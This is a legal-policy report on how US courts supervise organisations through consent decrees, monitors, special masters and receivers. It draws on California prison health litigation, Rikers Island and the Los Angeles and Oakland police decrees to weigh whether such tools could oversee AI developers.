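# Court supervision of AI developers through monitors, special masters and consent decrees

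## How courts supervise an organisation over time

In the United States, a judge who finds that an organisation has broken the law can award money and can also issue an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The judge can punish disobedience as contempt. Most injunctions need little further attention from the court, but a structural injunction needs continuing supervision because it requires an organisation, such as a prison system, a police department or a company, to change how it works. The court keeps the case open, often for years, to see that the change happens. The two sides can also agree to this kind of supervision through a consent decree (or consent judgment), a settlement that the judge enters as a court order, so that a breach is contempt as well as a breach of contract.

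Federal judges developed these tools mostly in suits against public bodies, beginning with the school desegregation cases that followed *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Judges can also use them against private companies, and so in principle against AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models. Whether the tools could provide lasting oversight of such a company depends first on what the law allows a judge to do.

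### From complaint to court order

A lawsuit over a Boston jail went through most of the stages. In 1971 people awaiting trial in the Charles Street Jail, built in 1848, sued the county sheriff and state and city officials. In 1973 the federal trial court found conditions there unconstitutional and ordered the officials to stop putting two detainees in a cell by a set deadline. Within months the officials told the court that they could not meet it. In 1977 the court ordered them to pay for a replacement, and in 1979 the parties agreed in a consent decree to a new jail with 309 single cells of 70 square feet each. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), after the sheriff had asked to change the decree.

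In that case, a judge decided liability and the parties negotiated the remedy. Many defendants settle before any finding against them, while denying wrongdoing.

Either way, the judge has to approve the settlement. In the Ninth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes California's, a judge should enter a consent decree that is fair, reasonable and equitable and does not violate the law or public policy. *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) sets out this test. In it, Meta and a group of state attorneys general asked a judge to approve the settlement of a suit over young users. On procedure, the judge checks whether experienced lawyers bargained hard and at arm's length, and presumes the decree valid if they did. On substance, the terms must fall within the general scope of the complaint, further the aims of the law behind it and not violate the statute on which the plaintiffs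 sued. This standard is forgiving. Both sides also want the deal by the time the judge applies it, so unless an outsider objects, nobody in the courtroom has a reason to point out its weaknesses.

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to give the reasons for it, state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or not do. The injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else acting in concert with them, provided that these people have actual notice of it. Specific terms protect a defendant from being punished for misreading a vague order. An order that told an AI developer to "operate safely" would probably be too vague to enforce. An order to run a listed set of tests before each release would stand a better chance, but the list would start going out of date immediately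 because the technology changes quickly.

Under Rule 62(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction or receivership stays in force during an appeal unless the court decides otherwise.

Federal courts are also limited in whom their orders can protect. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) the Supreme Court considered three injunctions that barred officials from applying President Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship to anyone in the country. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, concluded that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress gave the federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789, because courts of equity issued nothing like them at the time. A federal judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not go further to protect other people. Barrett gives the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. If one resident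 sues and wins, the other residents benefit only incidentally. If the noise starts again, only the resident who sued can enforce the judgment.

The defendants in *CASA* were government officials, but the reasoning concerns the general power of federal courts in equity, so it presumably applies to company defendants as well. How much it would matter for an AI developer depends on the remedy. Changing a model that all customers share would affect all of them, even if the court ordered the change only to give one plaintiff relief, whereas a change to how the company handles one person's data can be limited to that person. Plaintiffs who want broader relief can bring a class action, which the majority treated as the proper route to relief for a large group. States can also argue that they need a broad order to get complete relief themselves, and the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide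 how far that argument goes.

### Monitors, special masters and receivers

Judges have full dockets and no inspectors, so a court usually needs someone else to find out what happens inside an organisation between hearings. American courts use three main roles for this, with quite different powers.

A monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on compliance but does not run the organisation. No federal rule defines the post. The decree or settlement creates it and sets what the monitor may see, how often the monitor reports and for how long. Usually the parties propose a candidate, the judge approves the choice and the defendant pays for the monitor. A monitor can criticise and recommend but normally cannot issue orders. Monitors also appear in deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company meets set conditions. Judges have very little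 say in these agreements.

A special master works for the judge. Masters did mostly clerical work for courts in the nineteenth century, according to Ferleger's (2004) history of the post, and the federal equity rules of 1912 allowed judges to use them only under an "exceptional condition". Judges later used them far more widely anyway, and a 2003 amendment to the rules reflected this wider use. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, describes masters as one way for a generalist judge to handle scientific and technical questions, the use that would matter most with an AI developer.

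Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now governs the appointment of masters. A judge may appoint one for duties to which the parties consent, or for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. A third, narrower ground covers certain trials without a jury. The parties get notice and may suggest names, but the *Benchbook* (2023) of the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals (ACAN) reads the rule as allowing an appointment over their objection. The candidate must swear an affidavit disclosing any conflict that would disqualify a judge, and a conflicted candidate can serve only if the parties waive the conflict and the court approves. The appointing order must state the master's duties, including any power to investigate, and when the master may talk privately with the judge or with one side.

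A master can run hearings and, when taking evidence, use the court's power to compel it. Each side ordinarily has 21 days to object to the master's report. The judge then decides disputed findings of fact and conclusions of law afresh, although the parties can agree to give the master's factual findings more weight. A master can impose lesser sanctions on a party, such as those for withholding evidence, but can only recommend contempt. The court sets the master's fee and divides it among the parties according to their means, the size of the dispute and how far each made the master necessary. It can also pay the fee from a fund under its control. ACAN points out that sovereign immunity can prevent a court from charging a government defendant.

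A receiver replaces an organisation's management. The judge transfers powers from the people who run the organisation to an appointee, who can then hire, spend and sign contracts as far as the appointing order allows. The receivership is usually funded by the organisation or from the property the receiver holds. Rule 66 leaves the administration of a receivership to historical practice and local rules. It also requires a court order to dismiss a case in which a judge has appointed a receiver, so a defendant cannot end the receivership just by settling with the plaintiffs. Rule 70 gives judges a narrower version of this power. When a party fails to perform a specific act in time, the court can appoint someone else to perform it at that party's expense.

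Courts use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Some judges appoint a "monitor" under Rule 53, which gives that person a master's powers. Antitrust judgments sometimes set up a technical committee, a panel of experts who help enforce the judgment and have access to the company's systems. The appointing order is a better guide to an appointee's powers than the title.

### Reports, breaches and contempt

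Most supervision is paperwork. The supervisor reports, the defendant answers, and the lawyers argue over whether a missed deadline or a poor audit amounts to a breach. If they cannot agree, the plaintiffs ask the judge to enforce the order. The judge often responds first with a clearer order and a new deadline.

Contempt comes after that. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt, the usual kind in these cases, is meant to make the defendant comply, typically through a fine that grows daily until it does. The plaintiffs need a clear order, because a judge should not hold a party in civil contempt where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether its conduct was wrongful, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019).

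Fines for contempt can be large, as in an Arizona case that the Supreme Court recounted in *Horne v. Flores* (2009). In 2000 a federal trial court ruled that the state was violating the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, because its funding for pupils learning English in the town of Nogales bore no relation to what teaching them cost. Five years later the state had still not fixed the problem, so the judge set a 90-day deadline. The state missed it and was held in contempt in December 2005. Fines were to start early in the 2006 legislative session at $500,000 a day and rise to $2 million a day. By March they had exceeded $20 million, and the legislature passed a funding bill.

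The fines got the legislature to act after years of orders had failed to. But the trial judge found the new law inadequate, an appeals court threw out both that ruling and the fines, and in October 2007 the trial court held the state in contempt a second time. The Supreme Court then reversed the decision that had left the original order in force. A defendant with the money and patience to keep litigating may reasonably hope that a contempt fine will be overturned before the case ends.

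### Changing and ending an order

A defendant usually seeks release from a court order under Rule 60(b)(5). The rule allows a court to relieve a party from a judgment if the party has satisfied it, if a court has reversed an earlier judgment on which it rests, or if applying it in future "is no longer equitable". The party must ask within a reasonable time, but there is no fixed deadline, and the order remains in force while the judge considers the request.

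For decades many judges read "no longer equitable" strictly. In *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), where meat packers wanted to loosen an antitrust decree, the Supreme Court had said that a defendant must show a "grievous wrong". The Boston jail case reopened the question. The planners had expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose, and by 1984 construction had not started. In 1985 the trial court allowed a larger jail, still with single cells. Four years later, with construction under way, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, which would have raised the capacity to 610. The trial judge refused, partly because of *Swift* and partly because a separate cell for each detainee was perhaps the most important thing the inmates had won.

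In *Rufo* the Supreme Court set that refusal aside and, for decrees that reform public institutions, replaced the "grievous wrong" test with a two-step one. The party that wants the change must first prove a significant change in facts or in law. The judge then asks whether the proposed modification is "suitably tailored" to that change. New facts can justify a modification if they make compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it unchanged would harm the public interest. Inconvenience does not justify one, and the defendant may not use the occasion to reduce the decree to the constitutional minimum. A party that anticipated the problem when it signed has the heavy burden of showing that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief.

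Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but worried that the majority had limited the trial judge's discretion in a new way, since a judge might reasonably find that the inmates would never have settled without single cells. Two dissenting justices would have upheld the refusal.

*Horne* went further in the defendants' favour. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the lower courts should have asked whether Arizona was still violating the federal statute, instead of whether it had fixed its funding for English learners as the original order required. They should have taken into account the state's new teaching method, a new federal education law, better management in the Nogales schools and more money overall. Once a state has put a "durable remedy" in place, Justice Alito wrote, continued enforcement is "not only unnecessary, but improper". The majority was concerned that officials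 sometimes welcome a decree because it wins them money that the legislature would refuse, and that the decree then binds successors who never agreed to it.

Kelley, in a note on *Horne* in the *Yale Law Journal*, found lower courts confused about what makes a remedy "durable" and about whether the decision covers injunctions, consent decrees or both. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 sets separate, stricter rules for prison cases.

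It is also uncertain how much of this a company can use. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, reported that lower courts were divided over applying *Rufo* outside the reform of public institutions. Two appeals courts had adopted it for antitrust decrees in 1995, one of them in a case about AT&T, though Goldfarb found that both had added a further requirement. Much of the reasoning in *Horne* concerns voters, state budgets and the independence of states from federal judges, which does not help a private firm. Changed facts are a more promising argument for an AI developer, whose products may be quite different two years after the decree. But under *Rufo*, a party ordinarily cannot rely on changes it anticipated when it agreed to the decree. Everyone in the industry expects rapid change, so a developer that signs a decree today would find it hard to argue that such change was unforeseen,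 especially if the decree mentions it.

Some orders end without a ruling on such a motion. *Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation* (2017) distinguishes death by dissolution, when a court lifts the order, from death by design and death by disuse. Death by design happens when the order's own terms end it, such as through an expiry date. Death by disuse happens when nobody enforces the order, even though it is still legally in force.

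### Whether judges should do this work

The classic case against courts supervising organisations comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) argues that courts are distinguished by how people take part in their decisions, which is by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to a judge. This works when a dispute has a few separable issues, but works badly for what Fuller called polycentric problems, which have many interacting parts. He compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. No litigant can argue usefully about effects that depend on everything else the judge might decide, and many of the people affected take no part in the case. A judge who takes on such a problem may fail, or may start consulting outsiders and guessing at facts in ways that no longer look like judging. Fuller accepted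 that this is a matter of degree, since almost every dispute has some polycentric element.

The Boston jail fits the description well. Giving more detainees single cells meant transferring others to crowded jails elsewhere and releasing some people whom the county would rather have held. Justice O'Connor observed that somebody had to suffer because the new jail was too small.

In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes argued that the traditional model of a lawsuit, a private dispute about a past event, no longer described what federal judges did. In the newer kind of case, there are many parties, who may change over time, the facts concern the future, and the judge stays involved after issuing the decree. Chayes cautiously favoured this role for judges because they are somewhat removed from politics, must respond to complaints that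 an agency could ignore, and can draw on information and people from outside the bureaucracy in question. He also thought that a judge can fit a broad public policy to a particular institution, which a legislature rarely has time to do.

*Destabilization Rights* (2004), by Charles Sabel and William Simon, accepts that judges are bad at writing detailed rules for schools or prisons, but argues that the more successful courts had largely stopped trying. In its account, a finding of liability unsettles an institution that has long failed and is insulated from ordinary political pressure. The parties then negotiate a provisional plan with measurable goals, publish the results and revise the plan as they learn. The court keeps pressure on them and requires disclosure, but leaves the details to people who know the institution.

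This partly answers Fuller's objection, because nobody has to predict how the whole web will move. But the approach depends heavily on measurement. It needs compliance metrics (measurable tests, set in or under the order, of whether the defendant has met a duty), and the defendant must not be able to quietly choose metrics that make it look good. Sabel and Simon also drew their evidence from public institutions, whose failures are fairly visible to the people living in them, whereas a company's failures may be visible only to its own engineers.

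### Five questions for each case

The rules and the quarrel over them suggest five questions to put to any court-supervised organisation, whether it runs prisons or trains AI models.

1. What can the supervisor see? The appointing order may give access to staff, raw records and working systems, or only to documents that the defendant has prepared.
2. Does the supervisor understand it? Access to a system is of little use to someone who cannot tell a meaningful test from an empty one.
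3. Whom does the supervisor depend on? The danger is capture, a drift towards serving the supervised organisation, or the supervisor's own fees, instead of the purpose of the order. It matters who chose the supervisor, who pays and who can end the appointment.
4. What happens on a breach? A finding may lead to a new deadline, a fine or the loss of control to a receiver, and a defendant will behave differently depending on which of these it really expects.
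5. How does supervision end? An order can stop on a fixed date, on proof of lasting change, after a successful motion under Rule 60(b)(5), or simply because everyone has lost interest.

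## California's prisons under a special master and a receiver

Federal courts have supervised health care in California's prisons since 1995, through two class actions that are still open. *Coleman* covers prisoners with serious mental illness, and *Plata* covers those with serious medical conditions. Both rest on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, which covers health care because prisoners cannot find a doctor on their own. The judges have tried expert reports, a special master, a receiver, a cap on the number of prisoners and large fines, so the two cases are useful for seeing what each tool adds.

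### Twelve years of reports

*Coleman* began in 1990. After a 39-day trial, the court found in 1995 that the prisons were chronically short of staff, had no effective way to ensure that staff were competent, and left mentally ill prisoners waiting months or years for care. The judge appointed a special master to oversee a reform plan. The court then ordered the prisons to follow a detailed guide to mental health care and has issued dozens of orders since, according to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*, a case history by lawyers for the prisoners.

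In 2007 the special master reported that care had improved slowly for years but was now getting worse. The prisons had hired more staff, but the number of prisoners had grown faster, and bunks filled rooms that staff had used for treatment. The suicide rate in 2006 was nearly 80% above the national average for prisons. The master concluded that 72.1% of that year's suicides involved inadequate assessment, treatment or intervention, and the figure for 2007 was 82%. These findings appear in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court decision that covered both cases.

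The master could see the problem and understood its cause, but had no power to hire a psychiatrist or build a treatment room.

### Why a judge took over medical care

*Plata* reached the same point much faster. Prisoners sued in 2001, and a year later the state agreed to an order requiring new medical policies at seven prisons in 2003 and at five more each year after. Court-appointed medical and nursing experts would check the work. Judge Thelton Henderson described what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005).

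In July 2004 the experts reported a pattern of seriously deficient doctors. The state agreed to a second order requiring an independent body to test its doctors, but it did not come close to complying, even after Henderson extended the deadlines. The experts and a consultant to the state also reviewed about 193 deaths, most of them from a single year, and the experts judged 34 to be serious and probably preventable. Based on their evidence, Henderson found that a prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days on average, which the state did not dispute.

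The reports failed mainly because nobody at headquarters could act on them. Four-fifths of the health division's senior management posts were vacant. The division had almost no usable data, and many medical staff thought of the prison warden as their real boss. Registered nurses earned 20 to 40% less than in the private sector, but the state bureaucracy delayed requests for higher pay as much as it delayed less urgent ones. The experts repeatedly warned headquarters that care at San Quentin put patients at risk of imminent death, and the department took a year to respond. Henderson asked the state to draft orders that would free it from its own bureaucratic requirements, but it submitted none.

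Courts weigh seven factors before they appoint a receiver for a public institution. The two most important are whether the plaintiffs face grave and immediate harm and whether milder measures have failed or would be futile. The others are whether insisting on compliance would bring only confrontation and delay, whether the institution has leaders who could turn it around, whether there is bad faith, whether resources are being wasted, and whether a receiver would provide a fairly quick remedy.

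Henderson considered the alternatives to a receiver. Holding officials in contempt would take time and could not give them an ability they admitted they lacked. A special master would add little, since the experts' guidance had not been enough. Cutting off the department's funding would hurt the patients. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would intrude on the state more than a receiver would, so he left those for later. He saw no need to accuse anyone of ill will.

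The judge also compared the prisons to a spider's web, Fuller's image for problems unsuited to courts, but concluded that somebody had to tackle the connected problems at once. Good doctors would not work without proper medical records, and the prisons needed good doctors to set up those records. This is a reasonable case for giving one person broad powers, though it does not show that a court should choose that person.

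The state did not oppose the receivership, and the unions for prison medical staff supported it. A private company would have much more reason to oppose one.

### The receiver's powers

*Order Appointing Receiver* (2006), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, suspended the corrections secretary's powers over medical care and gave them to a receiver, the health administrator Robert Sillen, from April 2006. Sillen could hire, discipline and fire staff, set the medical budget, buy and sell property, and renegotiate contracts, including those with unions. If a state law or a contract clearly prevented adequate care and nothing else would work, he could ask the judge to waive it. Legal scholars told the Los Angeles Times (*Judge Names Receiver to Fix Prison Health System*) that no federal receiver had ever taken over such a large prison operation.

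The receiver also had unlimited access to records, buildings, prisoners and staff, and could visit without warning and interview people in confidence. Anyone who obstructed this access risked being held in contempt. The state paid for everything, starting with $750,000 for the receiver's office, but the receiver depended much more on the judge, who approved the receiver's pay and could end the appointment at any time.

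The order was less strict about how the receiver's own work would be judged. It required the receiver to write a plan of action that included the metrics for measuring the receiver's progress. The receiver reported to the judge every two months, and an advisory board of up to five people could assist them both, but the order did not provide for an outside inspection of the medical care.

The receivership would end when the judge was satisfied that the state had "the will, capacity, and leadership" to maintain adequate care. That condition is much harder to meet and measure than a fixed date or a list of completed tasks.

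### Crowding and the Supreme Court

Even with these powers, the receiver struggled. In 2008 the receiver reported that the prisons were still short of medical staff and basic equipment, and that wardens did not have enough staff to obey the orders in both *Coleman* and *Plata*, so they had to choose every day which to break. By then the prisoners' lawyers in both cases had asked for a limit on the prison population.

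The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 makes court-ordered limits on prison populations difficult to obtain. Only a panel of three judges can impose one, and only after a less intrusive order has failed and the state has had a reasonable time to comply. The panel needs clear and convincing evidence that crowding is the primary cause of the violation and that no other relief will correct it. It must also give substantial weight to public safety.

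The judges from *Coleman* and *Plata* sat with an appeals judge as a three-judge panel and heard 14 days of testimony. California's prisons held about 156,000 people and were designed for just under 80,000. In 2009 the panel ordered the state to reduce the population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years, which could have meant up to 46,000 fewer prisoners. It let the state choose how to do this.

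In *Brown v. Plata* the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, explained why crowding had kept the other remedies from working. The state could not rely on new buildings because the legislature had held up the money for years. More than half of the psychiatrist posts were vacant, and the prisons had only half the clinic space they needed, so new staff would have had nowhere to see patients. Crowding also led to violence and then to lockdowns, of which there were 449 in 2006. During lockdowns, staff had to escort each patient to the clinic or bring care to the cells. The receiver was determined to fix medical care without reducing the prison population, but said that doing so would "all but bankrupt" the state. Kennedy accepted that crowding was not the only cause, and that both the receiver and the special master thought reducing the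 population would not be enough without other reforms.

The four dissenters objected to the order on several grounds. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, called it perhaps the most radical injunction in the country's history and argued that judges are not competent to run social institutions. The panel had set the limit by splitting the difference between the 130% that experts recommended and the 145% in a state review. Scalia also argued that forecasts about crime are policy judgments, and that appeals courts hardly review them once a trial court labels them findings of fact. The panel had also relied heavily on reports by the receiver and the special master, neither of whom had been cross-examined about them.

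Kennedy admitted that no scientific method could produce an exact figure. But the state had not tried to show that a number other than 130% would work, so the judges chose from the evidence they had. This answers the complaint about 137.5% fairly well, but not the complaint about the reports, because a judge who cannot assess technical findings has to trust the person who wrote them. That would be at least as true of tests on an AI model as of findings about hospital beds.

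Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the panel had given too little weight to the risk of crime and had wrongly refused up-to-date evidence about the prisons. Kennedy replied that the panel had considered recent expert inspections and that the state could not identify any important evidence it had been unable to present.

Compliance with the cap was easier to check than compliance with the earlier orders. The state could argue for years about whether its care was adequate, but a count of prisoners showed whether it was over the limit. The state still missed the deadline. In 2013 it asked the panel to lift the cap, and the judges refused and threatened contempt, according to a timeline in the Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*. In 2014 they ordered specific measures, including more time off sentences and earlier parole hearings for elderly prisoners. The state met the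 limit in February 2015. By October 2026 the prisons held about 86,000 people, compared with roughly 160,000 in 2006. Part of the early reduction came from keeping people convicted of certain felonies in county jails instead.

### Whether fewer prisoners died

It is hard to say how much safer medical care became. Official reviewers classed 66 deaths in 2006 as preventable or possibly preventable, out of the total of 426 that Dannenberg reports in *Of 426 California Prisoner Deaths in 2006, 66 Found to be Preventable*. The number hardly changed in the first years of the receivership, with 68 in 2007 and 66 in 2008, then fell by 30% to 46 in 2009, before the Supreme Court upheld the population cap.

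Alito used the same reviews but counted only the deaths that reviewers thought likely to be preventable, which fell 83%, from 18 in 2006 to 3 in 2007. The majority had also counted "possibly preventable" deaths, in which reviewers thought better care would have had about an even chance of saving the patient. Subtracting Alito's figures from the majority's shows that these deaths rose from 48 to 65. Perhaps the worst errors became rarer while ordinary ones continued, or the reviewers became more lenient. The statewide medical director chaired the committee that did the 2006 review, so the prison health system was largely reviewing its own care.

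Later figures are difficult to compare with these. *Analysis of 2018 Inmate Mortality Reviews in the California Correctional Healthcare System* (2019), by the prison health service, California Correctional Health Care Services (CCHCS), used an interim system that sorted deaths by "opportunities for improvement". The *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (2026), by J. Clark Kelso, the receiver since 2008, states that overdose deaths fell between 2023 and 2024 and that about 19,700 prisoners now receive medication for addiction.

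In 2005, before the takeover, the state was already spending over $1 billion a year on prison health without producing good care, and Henderson found that much of the money was wasted. Much of the later spending went on construction, including a prison hospital with more than 1,000 inpatient beds, which opened in 2013, and a programme to build or renovate clinics, which began in 2012 and is due to finish in 2027.

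### Fines, then a second receiver

Mental health care stayed under a special master for 30 years. Judge Kimberly Mueller took over *Coleman* from Judge Lawrence Karlton. In June 2024 she held the state in contempt because its prisons still had too few mental health staff, and fined it more than $110 million. San Quentin News, a newspaper produced by prisoners, reported that a federal appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in March 2025.

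The fines did not fill the posts. Independent Voter News' *California Prison Health Care Is Still Failing* describes a state audit that found vacancy rates rose between 2019 and 2024, despite wage increases and bonuses. In the Arizona case about pupils learning English, fines prompted the legislature to pass a bill, which was within its power, but California could not get more psychologists just by deciding to. Henderson had made much the same argument against contempt in 2005.

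Mueller then followed Henderson's example. In a July 2024 order in *Coleman, et al v. Schwarzenegger, et al* (2024), Mueller asked the parties to explain why the court should not start proceedings to appoint a temporary receiver. The special master discussed the job with Kelso, but the court kept searching. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that three candidates turned it down before Mueller chose Colette Peters, who had run the Federal Bureau of Prisons until January 2025. The prisoners' lead lawyer had strongly objected to many things that happened at the bureau under Peters, but told KFF Health News that Peters was capable of this different job. Few people have comparable experience, so a court may have to accept a supervisor whose record is open to criticism.

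Peters took over in 2025 after a four-month trial period and can negotiate with unions and buy or sell state property, according to Abridged's *A new Sacramento judge will oversee decades-old mental health case for prisons*. About 34,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, had been diagnosed with serious mental illness. Mueller has since retired, and Judge Troy Nunley took over the case in January 2026. The case no longer has a special master, according to RBGG, the law firm that represents the prisoners. The court has therefore lost an independent source of reports just as its own appointee starts to run the service. Peters now reports to the court every quarter.

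### Rikers Island

New York City took a similar path from reports to outside management. Under a 2015 settlement, a federal monitor, Steve Martin, began to report on violence in the city's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. He described the problem in detail for years, but the violence continued. Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt in 2024 and ordered the appointment of an outside manager in 2025. This official, called the remediation manager, has had broad authority over the Department of Correction since late January 2026.

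Unlike the *Coleman* court, Swain kept the monitor as well. This soon proved useful, because the judge did not have to depend on the managers for news of their own failures. Martin had at first seen "a positive shift" under a new mayor and a reform-minded commissioner, but in September 2026 the monitor told the judge in a letter that the department was "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency". Kost (2026) reported in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* that the letter surprised people who follow the jails closely. According to court filings by Martin and a deputy, the department's leaders were not coordinating and had rushed some plans while others stalled.

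Less than a month later the monitor reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis", as Kost noted in *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board* (2026). A manager with less than a year in the job could hardly have fixed jails that the city had failed to fix in ten, so the report is little evidence yet of whether outside management works. The city may instead solve the problem by closing Rikers. Mayor Zohran Mamdani set out a plan in November 2026 to do so by 2032, according to Scripps News' *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail* (2026).

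### Giving control back

Congress wrote the Prison Litigation Reform Act partly to stop orders from lasting this long. Officials can ask a judge to end an order two years after it is issued, and again one year after each refusal. They do not have to show changed circumstances, as they would under Rule 60(b)(5). The judge must either end the order or find in writing that it is still necessary to correct a current and ongoing violation, goes no further than necessary, and intrudes as little as possible. If the judge does not rule within 30 days, or 90 with good cause, the Act suspends the order until the judge does.

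The Act had a large effect nationally. In *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time* (2006), the law professor Margo Schlanger traced court orders against jails and prisons over several decades. She found that after 1996 fewer old orders remained in force and courts issued fewer new ones. Contrary to what many lawyers believed, the orders had not declined in the 1980s and early 1990s.

The court orders over California's prisons remained in force. In March 2009 the court refused the state's request to end the medical receivership and found that the receivership complied with the Act. In California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit, officials who want to end an order have to prove that the violation has stopped, and California could not prove this.

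Since 2015 the receiver, Kelso, has handed medical care back to the state one prison at a time. By June 2026 he had returned care at 31 prisons, three of which have since closed, and still controlled it at three. The most recent handover, on March 3, was of the California Health Care Facility, the prison hospital that opened in 2013. In April the California Office of the Inspector General, which inspects the state's prisons, published its *California Health Care Facility Cycle 7 Medical Inspection Report* (2026), which rated the hospital inadequate both on compliance with the rules and on the treatment of individual patients. The inspection covered the second half of 2024, so care may have improved before the handover. Still, the state regained control of its main prison hospital based on the receiver's judgment, while the latest outside rating was inadequate.

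The evidence that the courts helped is mostly the fall in the prison population and the improvement in the clinics. Prisoners are unpopular and mostly cannot vote, and Henderson thought that elected officials had lacked the will to protect them. Governor Schwarzenegger declared the crowding an emergency in 2006, yet the legislature was still delaying construction money four years later. It is hard to believe that California would have halved its crowding as quickly without the cap, although the courts took 20 years from the *Coleman* trial to achieve this.

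The argument against special masters and receivers is that the state may not keep up their work after they leave. In 2005 a senior corrections official testified that medical care was not the department's business and never would be. A department with that view has little reason to want a receiver gone, since the receiver does a job it never wanted and takes the blame when care is bad. A 1980 lawsuit had led to real improvements in medical care at San Quentin, but the prison let them lapse after the court's involvement ended. Henderson saw the results on a visit and took them as proof of poor leadership by the state. They also suggest that the earlier court improved care without making the state able to maintain it.

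The medical receivership has so far avoided repeating this mainly because it has not ended. Kelso still controls statewide medical policy, including at the prisons the state has taken back, and no judge has yet found that California meets the condition set in 2006.

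## Police departments under consent decrees in Los Angeles and Oakland

Los Angeles and Oakland accepted court supervision of their police within two years of each other. Each city expected it to last about five years, but it lasted 12 in Los Angeles and 23 in Oakland. In both cities the judges relied mainly on a monitor, much as the *Coleman* court relied on its special master, and neither city had a full receivership. The two cases are useful for judging how much a monitor can achieve and why supervision so often runs far past its planned end.

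### Two scandals and two kinds of plaintiff

In 1994, three years after Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King, Congress gave the US Justice Department the power to sue police departments over a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. In 2000, after the Rampart scandal exposed crimes by members of a Los Angeles police anti-gang squad, the Justice Department threatened to sue the city. The city agreed to a consent decree, which took effect in June 2001.

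The Los Angeles decree required officers to document street stops, tightened the rules on using force and called for an early warning system to identify problem officers. It also imposed strict audits of nearly all of the department's operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. ends oversight of L.A. police*. The monitor, Michael Cherkasky of the investigations firm Kroll, reported to Judge Gary Feess.

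Private plaintiffs brought Oakland's case. In 2000 a rookie officer reported a group of colleagues known as the "Riders" for beating people, planting evidence and making false arrests in a mostly Black part of the city. Prosecutors never won a conviction, but 119 people sued the city and settled in 2003 for $11 million and a set of reforms, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The reforms included 51 tasks, many of them about how the department investigates complaints, supervises officers and reports force.

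Both agreements mostly regulated procedure. In Oakland, for example, investigators had to finish 85% of serious misconduct cases within 180 days. A monitor can check that from a list of dates, so it is a much clearer compliance metric than a duty to investigate "adequately". But a department could meet it with quick, careless investigations, so the monitor also has to read the files.

### Why release took so long

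When the Los Angeles decree was due to end in 2006, the city said it had completed 70% of the 191 reforms and asked Judge Feess to supervise only the rest. It argued that monitoring everything was expensive, with administrative costs of more than $10 million. Feess instead extended every term for three years. He went further than the monitor had asked and openly questioned whether the Justice Department was committed to seeing the reforms completed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Faces 3 More Years of Scrutiny*. One of the biggest unfinished reforms was the computer system for tracking officers' conduct, which the department had still not got working after five years.

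In June 2009 the Justice Department wanted to end the decree, but Judge Feess kept it in place for another month. He wanted assurances about biased policing, the evaluation of officers and a rule requiring certain officers to disclose their finances, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Judge Extends LAPD Oversight for 2 Weeks*. In July he replaced the decree with the US District Court's *Transition Agreement* (2009), which moved the remaining checks to the city's own inspector general. The ACLU of Southern California objected that skin color still affected whom the police stopped, questioned and arrested. Feess dismissed the case in May 2013 in a three-line order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge lifts LAPD consent decree* (2013).

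Los Angeles spent eight years under the full decree and nearly four under a lighter arrangement. In that second period, the city had to show that its own inspector general could do the monitor's job, while the judge could still step in.

Oakland's case was much less orderly. In 2012 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Judge Thelton Henderson, who had already put California's prison medical care under a receiver, to appoint one in Oakland. The city avoided a receivership by agreeing to a compliance director with power over policy and spending and, subject to the judge's approval, over the police chief's job. Henderson appointed Thomas Frazier, a former Baltimore police commissioner, in 2013, but removed him within a year and gave his powers to the monitor, Robert Warshaw. Warshaw was then responsible both for bringing the department into compliance and for deciding whether it complied, a weakness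 that *Coleman* largely shares today.

Scandals kept interrupting Oakland's reforms. In 2016 Henderson learned that the department had mishandled an investigation into officers' sexual exploitation of a teenager. Judge William Orrick, who took over the case, began a one-year trial period in 2022 that he intended to be the last, but early in 2023 the city fired its police chief after an inquiry into the handling of officer misconduct. The chief who took office in July 2026 was the department's 16th in about two decades. In Los Angeles, William Bratton ran the department from 2002 until after the full decree ended. Stable leadership probably explains much of the difference between the two cities, although constant trouble also causes departments to lose chiefs.

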